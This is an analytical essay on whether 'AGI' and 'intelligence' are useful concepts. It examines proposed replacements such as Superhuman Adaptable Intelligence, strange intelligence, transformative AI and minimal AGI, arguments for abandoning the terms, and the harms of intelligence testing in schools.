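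Chalmers also judges whether a new concept is worth the effort by the theses people can state with it. Philosophers took up "supervenience", for instance, because it let them state and dispute claims about whether everything is physical. By this standard, a new term for advanced AI should let people make useful claims that they could not make clearly with "AGI".

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

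In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun want to replace the term AGI entirely. They argue that AGI is the wrong goal for AI research because it rests on the mistaken idea that human intelligence is general. Evolution made humans good at what helped them survive, such as moving about and making sense of what they see. Chess feels harder to us than walking, but engineers found it much easier to automate. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer plays far better.

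People who call human intelligence general may mean that an educated adult can do many different things, or that humans can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both ideas are circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had already replied to this line of argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". In their view, a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

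Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are not general in this sense either. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

They are right about the fraction. A rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2<sup>100</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and most such rules have no description much shorter than a complete list of the cases. Nobody could learn a rule like that. But no existing computer could store the list either, so if this failure stops people from being general, nothing is general. Hassabis can accept the arithmetic and still call a mind general if it can learn far more kinds of thing than a chess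 program can.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for any definition of the field's goal. The definition must be feasible, so that somebody could in theory build what it describes. It must be internally consistent, which for them means that anything it calls general really is general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that every definition of AGI they examine fails at least one test.

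| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human thinking is not general |
| Hassabis: can do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
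| Morris and colleagues: performs a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources can't support so many skills at once |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent; not assessable | Covers only paid work; the list of tasks keeps growing |

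The charter's definition receives two verdicts because Goldfeder and colleagues list it twice, once under OpenAI's name and once, by mistake, as Morris and colleagues' definition. The verdicts don't contradict each other, since a definition can fail in more than one way.

All four verdicts of "not consistent" depend on the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their target "human-breadth AI", their definition would pass this test without any change to the concept. Goldfeder and colleagues also call that target unnecessarily narrow, but this objection to the goal would need a separate argument.

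A compound term need not mean what its parts suggest, either. A guinea pig is not a pig and does not come from Guinea. In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg says that people needed a name for AIs that were "general to the extent that people's intelligence is general". In this sense, the term involves no contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are only arguing about semantics. They reply that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal, because researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them. That worry about the name's effects is fair, but a misleading name doesn't make a definition inconsistent.

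The verdicts on feasibility rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem averages performance over all possible problems, weighted equally. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem does not rule out a system that does well by their measure. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that the tasks have little in common, but they accept elsewhere that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

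### Whether the replacement passes

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed replacement for AGI. It means intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. Its proponents would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Their definition is close to Chollet's, but they object to the word "general" and to using humans as the benchmark.

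SAI is more feasible, because a system that can learn each skill when it is needed doesn't have to hold all of them at once. But "any task", taken literally, includes noughts and crosses, which many adults play perfectly, so no machine could exceed them at it. The paper's abstract avoids this problem by referring instead to "anything important" that humans can do, but then someone has to choose which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open whether economic value, social agreement or something else should determine what is important, and say that the choice is largely separate from their argument.

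The choice of task weights can change which system counts as more intelligent. Suppose that system X needs 10 hours to learn to predict how proteins fold and 90 hours to learn to fold laundry, while system Y needs 60 hours for proteins and 20 for laundry. If the two tasks matter equally, X averages 50 hours and Y averages 40, so Y learns faster. If proteins matter three times as much as laundry, X averages 30 hours and Y averages 50, so X learns faster. Until someone specifies the weights, SAI cannot be assessed in the way the paper proposing it requires. Measuring only learning speed also ignores what designers built into a system, which Chollet's formula takes into account.

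The name "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is also misleading because it suggests a system that already outperforms people. A new system could qualify while being worse than a child at everything, if it could learn to do better. This mismatch would be a defect by the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to "general".

Goldfeder and colleagues' case for SAI also depends on specialists beating generalists. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either, and they cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein structures. Since then, the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude have produced outstanding results in mathematics, which is evidence against this view. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could keep up by sending tasks to specialised parts of itself. That makes their prediction hard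 to refute, because almost any successful general model might turn out to have such parts.

The proposal comes with a research programme that favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate events in order to plan. LeCun has advocated world models for years. The paper says that SAI does not dictate an architecture, but researchers who prefer other methods may still see the term as promoting a rival approach. The proposal got press attention, for example in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. Hassabis still uses "AGI". Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis uses it to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

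### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the whole series of terms from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence, which people often imagine as a single scale that AI will climb. The philosopher Susan Schneider had already drawn attention to "savant systems", such as chatbots, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Engineers would have to remove some of such a system's abilities, as well as add the missing ones, to make it match an ordinary person. Schneider warns that anyone who expects a humanlike stage before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

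Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that there is a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is partly arbitrary, as is the weighting of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

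Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence with the terms "familiar intelligence" and "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it works internally. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest we have met. They prefer these openly human-centred terms to ones that present human strengths as an objective standard. "Strange" also avoids a problem with "savant", which many autistic people associate with a stereotype.

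These terms do well by Chalmers's standard because they help to state a claim about evidence. We should expect a strange intelligence to make strange mistakes, so one absurd error is weak evidence that it lacks general ability. One high score on an IQ test is likewise weak evidence that it has general ability. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program misclassify an image badly by changing it in ways no person would notice. Critics have taken such failures to show that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

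We can still make some comparisons without a single scale of intelligence. If one system does better than another at everything, it comes out ahead whatever weights we give to different abilities. Superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains, is therefore still a meaningful idea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to it is mainly a prediction that people will keep some advantages as long as brains and machines work differently. "Strange" can't replace "AGI" in a forecast or a contract, because it describes how unlike us a system is rather than how capable it is.

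### Transformative AI, powerful AI and minimal AGI

Other new terms have more limited purposes. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky defined the term for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder he co-founded. The funder compared causes by how many people they affected and how deeply, so it wanted to classify AI by its impact.

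Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It qualifies if it can do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, at about the cost of human workers. Or it can qualify by driving the transition itself, for instance as a surveillance or weapons technology. He left open whether the system would be conscious or have most human abilities, because AI that excelled at a few kinds of science might be enough.

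When a term is defined by effects, people may not know that it applies until the effects have arrived. The name "transformative AI" was also confusing. Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining that it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "transformative technology". Readers already had a meaning in mind for "transformative", much as Goldfeder and colleagues fear they do for "general". The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* still describes its early grants as work on risks from transformative AI.

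Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found "AGI" imprecise and surrounded by hype. Under his definition, part of which the futurist Leonhard (2024) reproduces, the computing resources used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The concept thus requires both a level of ability and a scale of use, so the same model on a few machines would not qualify.

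Amodei (2026), in *The adolescence of technology*, still uses "powerful AI" and says it could be as little as one or two years away. Journalists seem to prefer other words. Fast Company's *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* (2024) presents the subject of the first essay as superintelligence, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the phrase "country of geniuses". An adjective as common as "powerful" makes a poor label. Legg objects to "advanced AI" because AlphaFold is advanced but very narrow, and one could object to "powerful" for the same reason.

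Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He set the bar there because many people would fail a higher one, and a system below it would fail at things we expect of almost anyone. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new physics and great symphonies, and artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg gave nearly the same definition of plain "AGI", so "minimal" distinguishes an existing concept from more demanding ones that now share its name. The distinction is useful because Legg often finds that people whose forecasts differ from his are using "AGI" differently, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

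The three terms, "transformative AI", "powerful AI" and "minimal AGI", would classify some imaginary systems differently.

| Imaginary system | Transformative AI | Powerful AI | Minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes civilisation through one field of science, but can do little else | Yes | No | No |
| Has every typical human mental ability, but costs far more than a worker | Probably not | No | Yes |
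| Runs as millions of fast expert scientists, but can't judge which of two cars in a picture is bigger | Probably | Probably | No |

Using separate words for a level of ability and an economic upheaval also reveals a disagreement that "AGI" could hide. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the usual definition of AGI could probably take over most jobs, and so would probably be transformative. Legg thinks minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionise the world, since a typical person is not an Einstein. They could settle this by finding out what such systems cost and how many tasks employers give them. If both just said "AGI", one meaning the ability and the other the upheaval, they might never identify this question. Chalmers expects this sort of benefit from keeping several concepts.

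Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system has to succeed at every task in a collection of perhaps thousands for which testers know how people typically perform. Then a team gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and the system fails if the team finds one.

This can't mean that a single mistake fails the test. Someone with a 99% chance of success at each of 1,000 tasks, with independent mistakes, would get through all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts. Testers would have to compare success rates on each task, and even then few people would match the typical rate on every one. A strange intelligence might also fail because of one odd gap, even if it outperformed people on almost every other task. Minimal AGI is therefore a poor early warning of what AI can do, although it may be a good sign that a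 machine has stopped failing in ways that surprise us.

The press has picked up Legg's term. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* also reports that he expected full AGI three to six years later. His own organisation does not use the term consistently. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay of the institute, which Legg co-directs, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to full AGI. When Legg told the *Financial Times* that same month that it was premature to declare AGI, readers who knew both definitions could not tell from the word alone which one he meant.

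### Pluralism about intelligence itself

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) discusses pluralism about what intelligence is, whereas Chalmers's pluralism is about which concepts are worth having. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how close they come to it. Intelligence pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a context, and that no single measure can capture them all.

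One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. In a forest, landmarks would serve it much better. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist replies that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description.

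One can accept either kind of pluralism without the other. Temperature is a single quantity, but doctors still use the concept of "fever" and cooks that of "simmering". Similarly, someone who believes intelligence is one universal capacity can use "transformative AI" for some purposes and "minimal AGI" for others. Conversely, an intelligence pluralist might want just one concept of AGI, fixed by agreement so that contracts can refer to it. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed positions. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to hold one, since they regard human intelligence as a set of specialised abilities but would measure every system by its speed of learning.

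Oldenburg and colleagues also identify a problem for intelligence pluralists. If intelligence is any cognitive strategy that helps a creature succeed in its environment, and we judge each creature only within its own environment, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent. They write that a concept "that applies to everything explains nothing". They suggest it would then be more useful to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others.

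Even this concept would separate ants from rocks, so "everything" is an exaggeration. But it would not separate ants from Astra, as people want a concept of machine intelligence to do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid this problem because they count intelligence as more general the wider the range of goals and environments it can handle. People manage in both deserts and forests, so their intelligence is more general than the ant's. Comparing people with Astra is harder, because each can do tasks the other can't, and the answer again depends on how much weight each task gets.

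Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does not depend on how this dispute turns out, because it refers to AI's effects on the world. A realist and a pluralist who disagree about whether ants and chatbots have anything in common can still agree on whether machines can do half of the world's paid work.

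## Abandoning the terms

Abandoning a term goes further than introducing an alternative such as "transformative AI" or "minimal AGI", because the aim is for people to stop using the original term. Herman Cappelen makes a general case for abandoning terms in *The Concept of Democracy* (2023). He argues that "democracy" and "democratic" are too defective to keep, and that people already have better ways to say what they mean by them.

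Critics of "intelligence" and "AGI" argue that these concepts refer to nothing, that they misdirect research, or that they harm people. A concept can have one of these faults without the others. The concept of a unicorn refers to nothing but is harmless. A patient can lose a job because of a diagnosis even when the disease it names is real.

### General intelligence and phlogiston

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston. The theory seemed to fit wood, which leaves only a little ash, but metals get heavier when they burn. Antoine Lavoisier explained both cases with oxygen, which materials take in as they burn, and chemists gave up phlogiston.

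Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks "general intelligence" should be abandoned too. She argued this at the Royal Society's event *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test* in October 2025 and summarised her argument in a post, which 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* quotes. She considers general intelligence an outmoded scientific concept that "does not refer to anything real". In her view, scientists can now better explain whatever it once explained by breaking intelligence down into many capabilities, which people, animals and machines can have in different combinations.

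In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor urges scientists to help delegitimise the concept in research and policy. Leaders could then stop asking when AGI will arrive and instead ask which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but do not yet have.

The science writer Philip Ball reported that Vallor, speaking at the Royal Society, dismissed AGI as meaningless, but the comparison with phlogiston implies that the term has a meaning and refers to nothing. Chemists could discover that there was no phlogiston only because they knew what it was supposed to do. Vallor's view also differs from that of sceptics who think people have general intelligence and machines lack it. Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have general intelligence, on the grounds that we credit individual people with it "on the basis of much weaker evidence", in a passage that Daily Nous quotes.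 If Vallor is right, we should not credit people with it either.

Psychologists can object that the general factor is real, since people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. But they could keep these correlations and deny that any single thing in the brain produces them, just as chemists kept their observations of burning when they gave up phlogiston. Vallor's comparison therefore works well against the idea that general intelligence is a hidden cause, but less well against using the phrase to summarize the correlations. Even that summary may not apply to machines, because their abilities need not vary together as ours do.

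The philosopher Tim Crane also denies that intelligence has a hidden nature, but he doesn't think the concept is empty. In the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, and what counts as doing well depends on the context. A person who is poor at logic may understand other people very well, and we rightly call that emotional intelligence. If Crane is right, researchers are mistaken to look for the nature of intelligence, but we can still be right to call a remark intelligent.

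Crane also concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence, because there is no single scale on which to rank people, animals and machines. This conclusion is too strong, because a system could still outperform people at everything, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) offers a formal version of the complaint about reference. It treats AGI as a relation between a system and several other things, including a range of tasks, the weight of each task and a budget of resources. Until somebody specifies these, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false. But this makes "AGI" less like "phlogiston" than like "to the left of", which is also incomplete until we know what the thing is to the left of. In that case we supply the missing information instead of abandoning the phrase.

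### AGI as a product

4gravitons agrees with Vallor about the science. Computer scientists can describe a machine by its memory, its speed and the algorithms it runs, without needing a general quantity as well. People use heuristics, which are fast but unreliable methods, for many tasks, and no heuristic is good for everything. But 4gravitons treats "AGI" as an economic term, so it doesn't have to refer to anything scientists recognise.

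One analogy for AGI is the word processor. In the 1960s, handling documents took a great deal of labour, most of it done by women. "Processing words" is not a single ability, since typewriters already did part of the job and people are still paid to write. Yet people know what a word processor is, and it transformed secretarial work without taking over all of it. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that could do enough intellectual tasks that employers would use it instead of hiring people.

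This is a good answer to the charge that "AGI" refers to nothing, but it assumes that many intellectual tasks come bundled. Typing, correcting and copying do, because they are all operations on the same text. It is less clear that research mathematics and office administration do, since GPT-6 Astra was much better at the first than the second. If machines took over such tasks one at a time over many years, there might never be a single product for "AGI" to name. Vallor could also accept the economic sense and still object when policymakers treat AGI as a scientific threshold.

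Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar complaint about the older and broader term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein structures, play chess, recommend products and match photographs of faces. The shared name suggests that a single flexible system does all of these things, when engineers built separate systems for separate purposes. Her criticism applies to chess programs and protein predictors, but much less to recent language models. Astra works on unfamiliar games, mathematics and computer use, so "general-purpose model" seems a fair description of it.

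### Six traps for AI research

Even if "AGI" refers to something, it may be a bad goal for researchers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a trap they call Illusion of Consensus, in which people think they share a goal because they use the same word. For example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach both talk about AGI, but Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth, while Bach also requires efficient learning. When nobody notices a disagreement like this, nobody discusses which goal is better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to the disagreement itself. Legal scholars have argued that the contested meaning of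 "privacy" is useful, because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

The problem called "Supercharging Bad Science" arises when researchers test claims that are too vague to be disproved. One team took a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this resembled what people do when they imagine. Researchers also find something interesting while exploring their data, then present it as if they had set out to test it. A vague hypothesis about AGI makes this easier, because almost any good result can seem to support it.

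Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence. Their formula is mathematical, but it reflects a decision to count success at any goal towards intelligence, whether or not achieving that goal does anyone good.

In the Goal Lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades, and it revived in the 2010s partly because the available hardware happened to suit it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that money and fame now favour AGI in a similar way. They are wary even of Chollet's ARC tests, which he designed to improve on ordinary benchmarks, because the publicity around them encourages another race for high scores.

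Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but they can't do that if it is supposed to work in every condition. "General" is also ambiguous. Bender distinguishes a system that handles new data of a familiar kind, an algorithm that can be trained for different tasks, and a program that learns as flexibly as a person. Handling new data of a familiar kind is weak evidence that a system can learn that flexibly.

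Normalized Exclusion concerns the people and disciplines that have no say in setting the goals. The paper's example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after it was discovered. Exclusion should matter more for AGI, which is supposed to serve everyone, but the cost of computing limits the work to a few companies. One of them, OpenAI, reportedly agreed with Microsoft in 2023 that it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. People whose needs are unprofitable to meet would have little influence on that goal.

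Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals in many ways, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing goals. This could mean spreading computing resources over different lines of research instead of putting most of them into AGI. If researchers still want one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

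They also consider the reply that a better definition would avoid the traps. They admit they can't rule this out, and credit Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* with avoiding the Illusion of Consensus. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. And however carefully researchers define the term, "intelligence" and "generality" sound like things that would help with almost any problem, so the hype would probably continue.

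The argument for specific goals is convincing, and others have since reached similar conclusions. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes a *Science* article arguing that Turing's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI. There is less evidence that the word "AGI" makes things worse. The gorilla error, the neglect of deep learning and the race for benchmark scores could all have happened even if nobody had ever used the word, so dropping it would not prevent similar cases. "Benefiting human beings" is also at least as contested as "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle its meaning through democratic deliberation, but people could deliberate about the meaning of "AGI" too.

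Companies that say they are pursuing AGI have produced models that solve very hard mathematics problems, so their research has not been fruitless. Whether it was misdirected depends on what the same money and talent would have achieved elsewhere, which nobody knows.

### Intelligence in schools

The most direct examination of "intelligence" by a conceptual engineer concerns harm to people. *Education without intelligence* (Gatley, 2025) argues that teachers should avoid the word "intelligent", much as they already avoid "stupid". Jane Gatley used to teach in English schools where new pupils sat a test much like an intelligence test. The schools turned the results into predicted grades, showed these to the pupils as targets, and judged teachers by whether their classes did better than predicted. After a later round of tests, the schools sent predictions to universities. In the United States,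 admissions tests such as the SAT measure something close to general intelligence.

Gatley finds that the concept serves two purposes in education: selection, which means choosing the best candidates for scarce places, and support, which means finding out which pupils need what help. She thinks both are worthwhile. But a concept can serve its purpose and still have bad side effects, so she also asks whether it harms students or society, and counts it as defective if it harms either.

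The concept behind IQ, which treats intelligence as general, inherited and stable, fails both tests. The psychologist Henry Goddard used intelligence tests to label 3% of the US population "feebleminded". Thirty-three states passed laws allowing such people to be sterilised, and institutions sterilised more than 60,000. Schools today do nothing comparable, but some English counties still select children for secondary school at eleven, and the label "not smart" can be devastating to a child who fails. Even a perfectly accurate test would do this harm, because any test that identifies some children as able marks others as less able.

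The harm to society comes from tests that look neutral but are not. A North Carolina report found that, after allowing for other factors, Black students' predicted SAT scores were 104 points below those of White students. In a 1979 study, English children did better than Zambian children on a test with pen and paper, Zambian children did better with wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay, which was familiar to neither. The concept isn't even very useful for supporting students. Dyslexia is unrelated to IQ, and educators in Sweden found decades ago that IQ scores did not predict which children would benefit from remedial classes.

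The study with wire and clay is good evidence that a test can favour one group through its materials. The gap in SAT scores is harder to interpret, because the test may be biased or may correctly measure the effects of worse schools and less money. Either way, selecting people by the test passes on an injustice, but in the second case a different test may do the same.

### Three repairs and a replacement

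Gatley considers three ways of repairing the concept. Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, would return to what he takes to be its ordinary meaning, an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theory. A teacher can judge this only by watching how quickly a child learns over time, and would use the judgement to plan and pace lessons, not to select pupils. Gatley agrees that this is less harmful than IQ. But teachers have prejudices, and a child whose teacher thinks her unintelligent will suffer for it even without a test.

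The psychologist Howard Gardner would replace one intelligence with several, such as linguistic, spatial and musical intelligence. This sounds kinder, because a child who lacks one may have another. But Gatley cites a 2006 study that found that most of Gardner's intelligences correlate closely with general intelligence, so the same children would tend to do badly on most of them. The main exceptions are musical and bodily intelligence, and children would notice that schools and employers value these less. Separate intelligences also allow more stereotypes, such as the idea that women are naturally better with people.

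This reply is in tension with Vallor's argument. If the same children do well or badly at nearly everything, "general intelligence" describes a real pattern. Critics who want to drop the concept because it harms people therefore don't need to claim that it refers to nothing, and their case may be stronger without that claim.

The philosopher Catherine Malabou proposes the most radical repair. She regards intelligence as a process that can change throughout life and that belongs to communities, not individuals. This avoids the harms, since nobody could label a child unintelligent, but it also prevents anyone from using the concept to select or support a child. Only the move from individuals to communities has this drawback. Gatley does not consider a version in which individuals have intelligence but it can grow. Her worry about prejudiced teachers would still apply to that version, but much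 of her case against IQ depends on the assumption that intelligence is fixed.

Gatley concludes that schools should measure competence, meaning how good a student is at a particular thing at a particular time. She takes the idea from Gilbert Ryle, who held that a boxer's cleverness consists in how he fights, whether or not he plans his moves. Hand objects that this is not what "intelligent" means, since we can call a child intelligent without having any activity in mind. Gatley can accept this, because she is proposing that schools use a different concept, not redefining the word.

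Suppose a student hopes to study medicine. If an intelligence test predicts that she will get low grades, her teacher can say little except that she is the wrong sort of candidate. But if she does badly in a science test, they can discuss what went wrong, what would help, and whether another course might suit her better.

Gatley limits this conclusion to education. She even objects that Malabou's definition would leave us unable to ask whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a cow. She also does not want the government to ban the word "intelligence" from schools, which she thinks would be heavy-handed.

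### Whether competence does the same harm

Tests of competence seem clearly better than intelligence tests for deciding what support a child needs. Unlike an IQ score, a reading test shows that a dyslexic child needs help with reading. A low mark in one subject is also a narrower judgement than a low IQ, and the school can act on it.

Selection is more difficult. One applicant to medical school might get 80% in chemistry after two years of private tuition, and another 72% at a school with no chemistry teacher. The first is more competent now, but the second might well overtake her after a year of the same teaching. Americans who defend aptitude tests argue on these grounds that attainment is a poor guide to potential when schools are unequal. Gatley gives good reasons to think that aptitude tests don't remove the effects of background, but this doesn't show that measures of competence would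 do better. She complains that selection tests at eleven ignore family support and spending on preparation, but a chemistry exam ignores them too.

In reply to Gardner, she observes that British pupils in the top class for one subject are often in the top class for all of them. This creates a further problem, because measuring competence subject by subject may then sort the same children into the same groups. Children near the bottom of every class will conclude that they are unintelligent, even if nobody uses the word. Teachers who assess competence may also be prejudiced, though anonymous marking can help.

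The concept of competence therefore addresses harm to the student better than harm to society. Gatley calls the practical benefits "subtle but valuable", and she cites no study that compares schools using one concept with schools using the other. It would help to know whether pupils with equally low results feel or do better when their school describes those results as marks in particular subjects.

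### Who gains from the word

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of "AGI" mostly suit the economic interests of those who offer them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft used a much more exact criterion, a profit target. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition. Hanna and Bender think the term is meant to evoke awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it.

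They add that this affects policy. Politicians and executives use the promise of AGI to justify public spending on data centres and limits on regulation, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has suggested that AGI will solve climate change, so we need not worry about AI's emissions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects the term with investments such as Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI.

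In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna make the more serious charge that the search for general intelligence is racist and ableist at its core. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. For a definition of intelligence, they cited a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genetics. They removed the citation after Bender and Hanna told them about its context.

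The episode shows how carelessly some researchers borrowed the concept, but a bad origin does not by itself make a concept bad. Francis Galton, who campaigned for eugenics, also helped invent the statistics of correlation, and few people would abandon those methods because of him. The history is relevant if people who use the concept still assume that a single number can rank everyone. Some definitions of AGI do assume something like this. But the researchers who adopted the term in 2002 used "general" to mean that a program could do many things, which doesn't require ranking people.

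The commercial argument is stronger because it concerns how people use the word now. It gives listeners good reason to ask for a definition whenever an executive announces AGI. Its weakness as a reason to abandon the word is that companies can sell their products just as well without it.

### The same confusion under another name

Several companies have begun to turn away from "AGI". Gizmodo reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has "always disliked" the term, and that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, calls it outdated. In November 2025 Microsoft set up a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", which the team's leader, Mustafa Suleyman, defined as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Fortune (2025) described Microsoft as the latest company to rebrand its work this way. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he preferred "super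 intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that whoever wins it "wins".

None of these changes made anything clearer. People can disagree about whether a system is superintelligent for all the same reasons they disagree about whether it is AGI, and the new word sounds more impressive. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype keep us "trapped in a world of broken metaphors". If the confusion comes from wanting one grand word for what AI companies are building, dropping any particular word won't end it. Successor terms such as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could cause the same confusion.

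Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have an answer to this, since they want specific goals rather than another name. The phrase "a model that reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist" avoids the confusion because it specifies what to test. But some people need to discuss many abilities together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) tells decision-makers that AGI is "a family of related concepts with different strategic implications". It then specifies that it means roughly human-level general capability, and keeps using the term. Biologists similarly keep using "species" despite having several rival definitions, and gardeners use "weed" although it corresponds to no botanical category.

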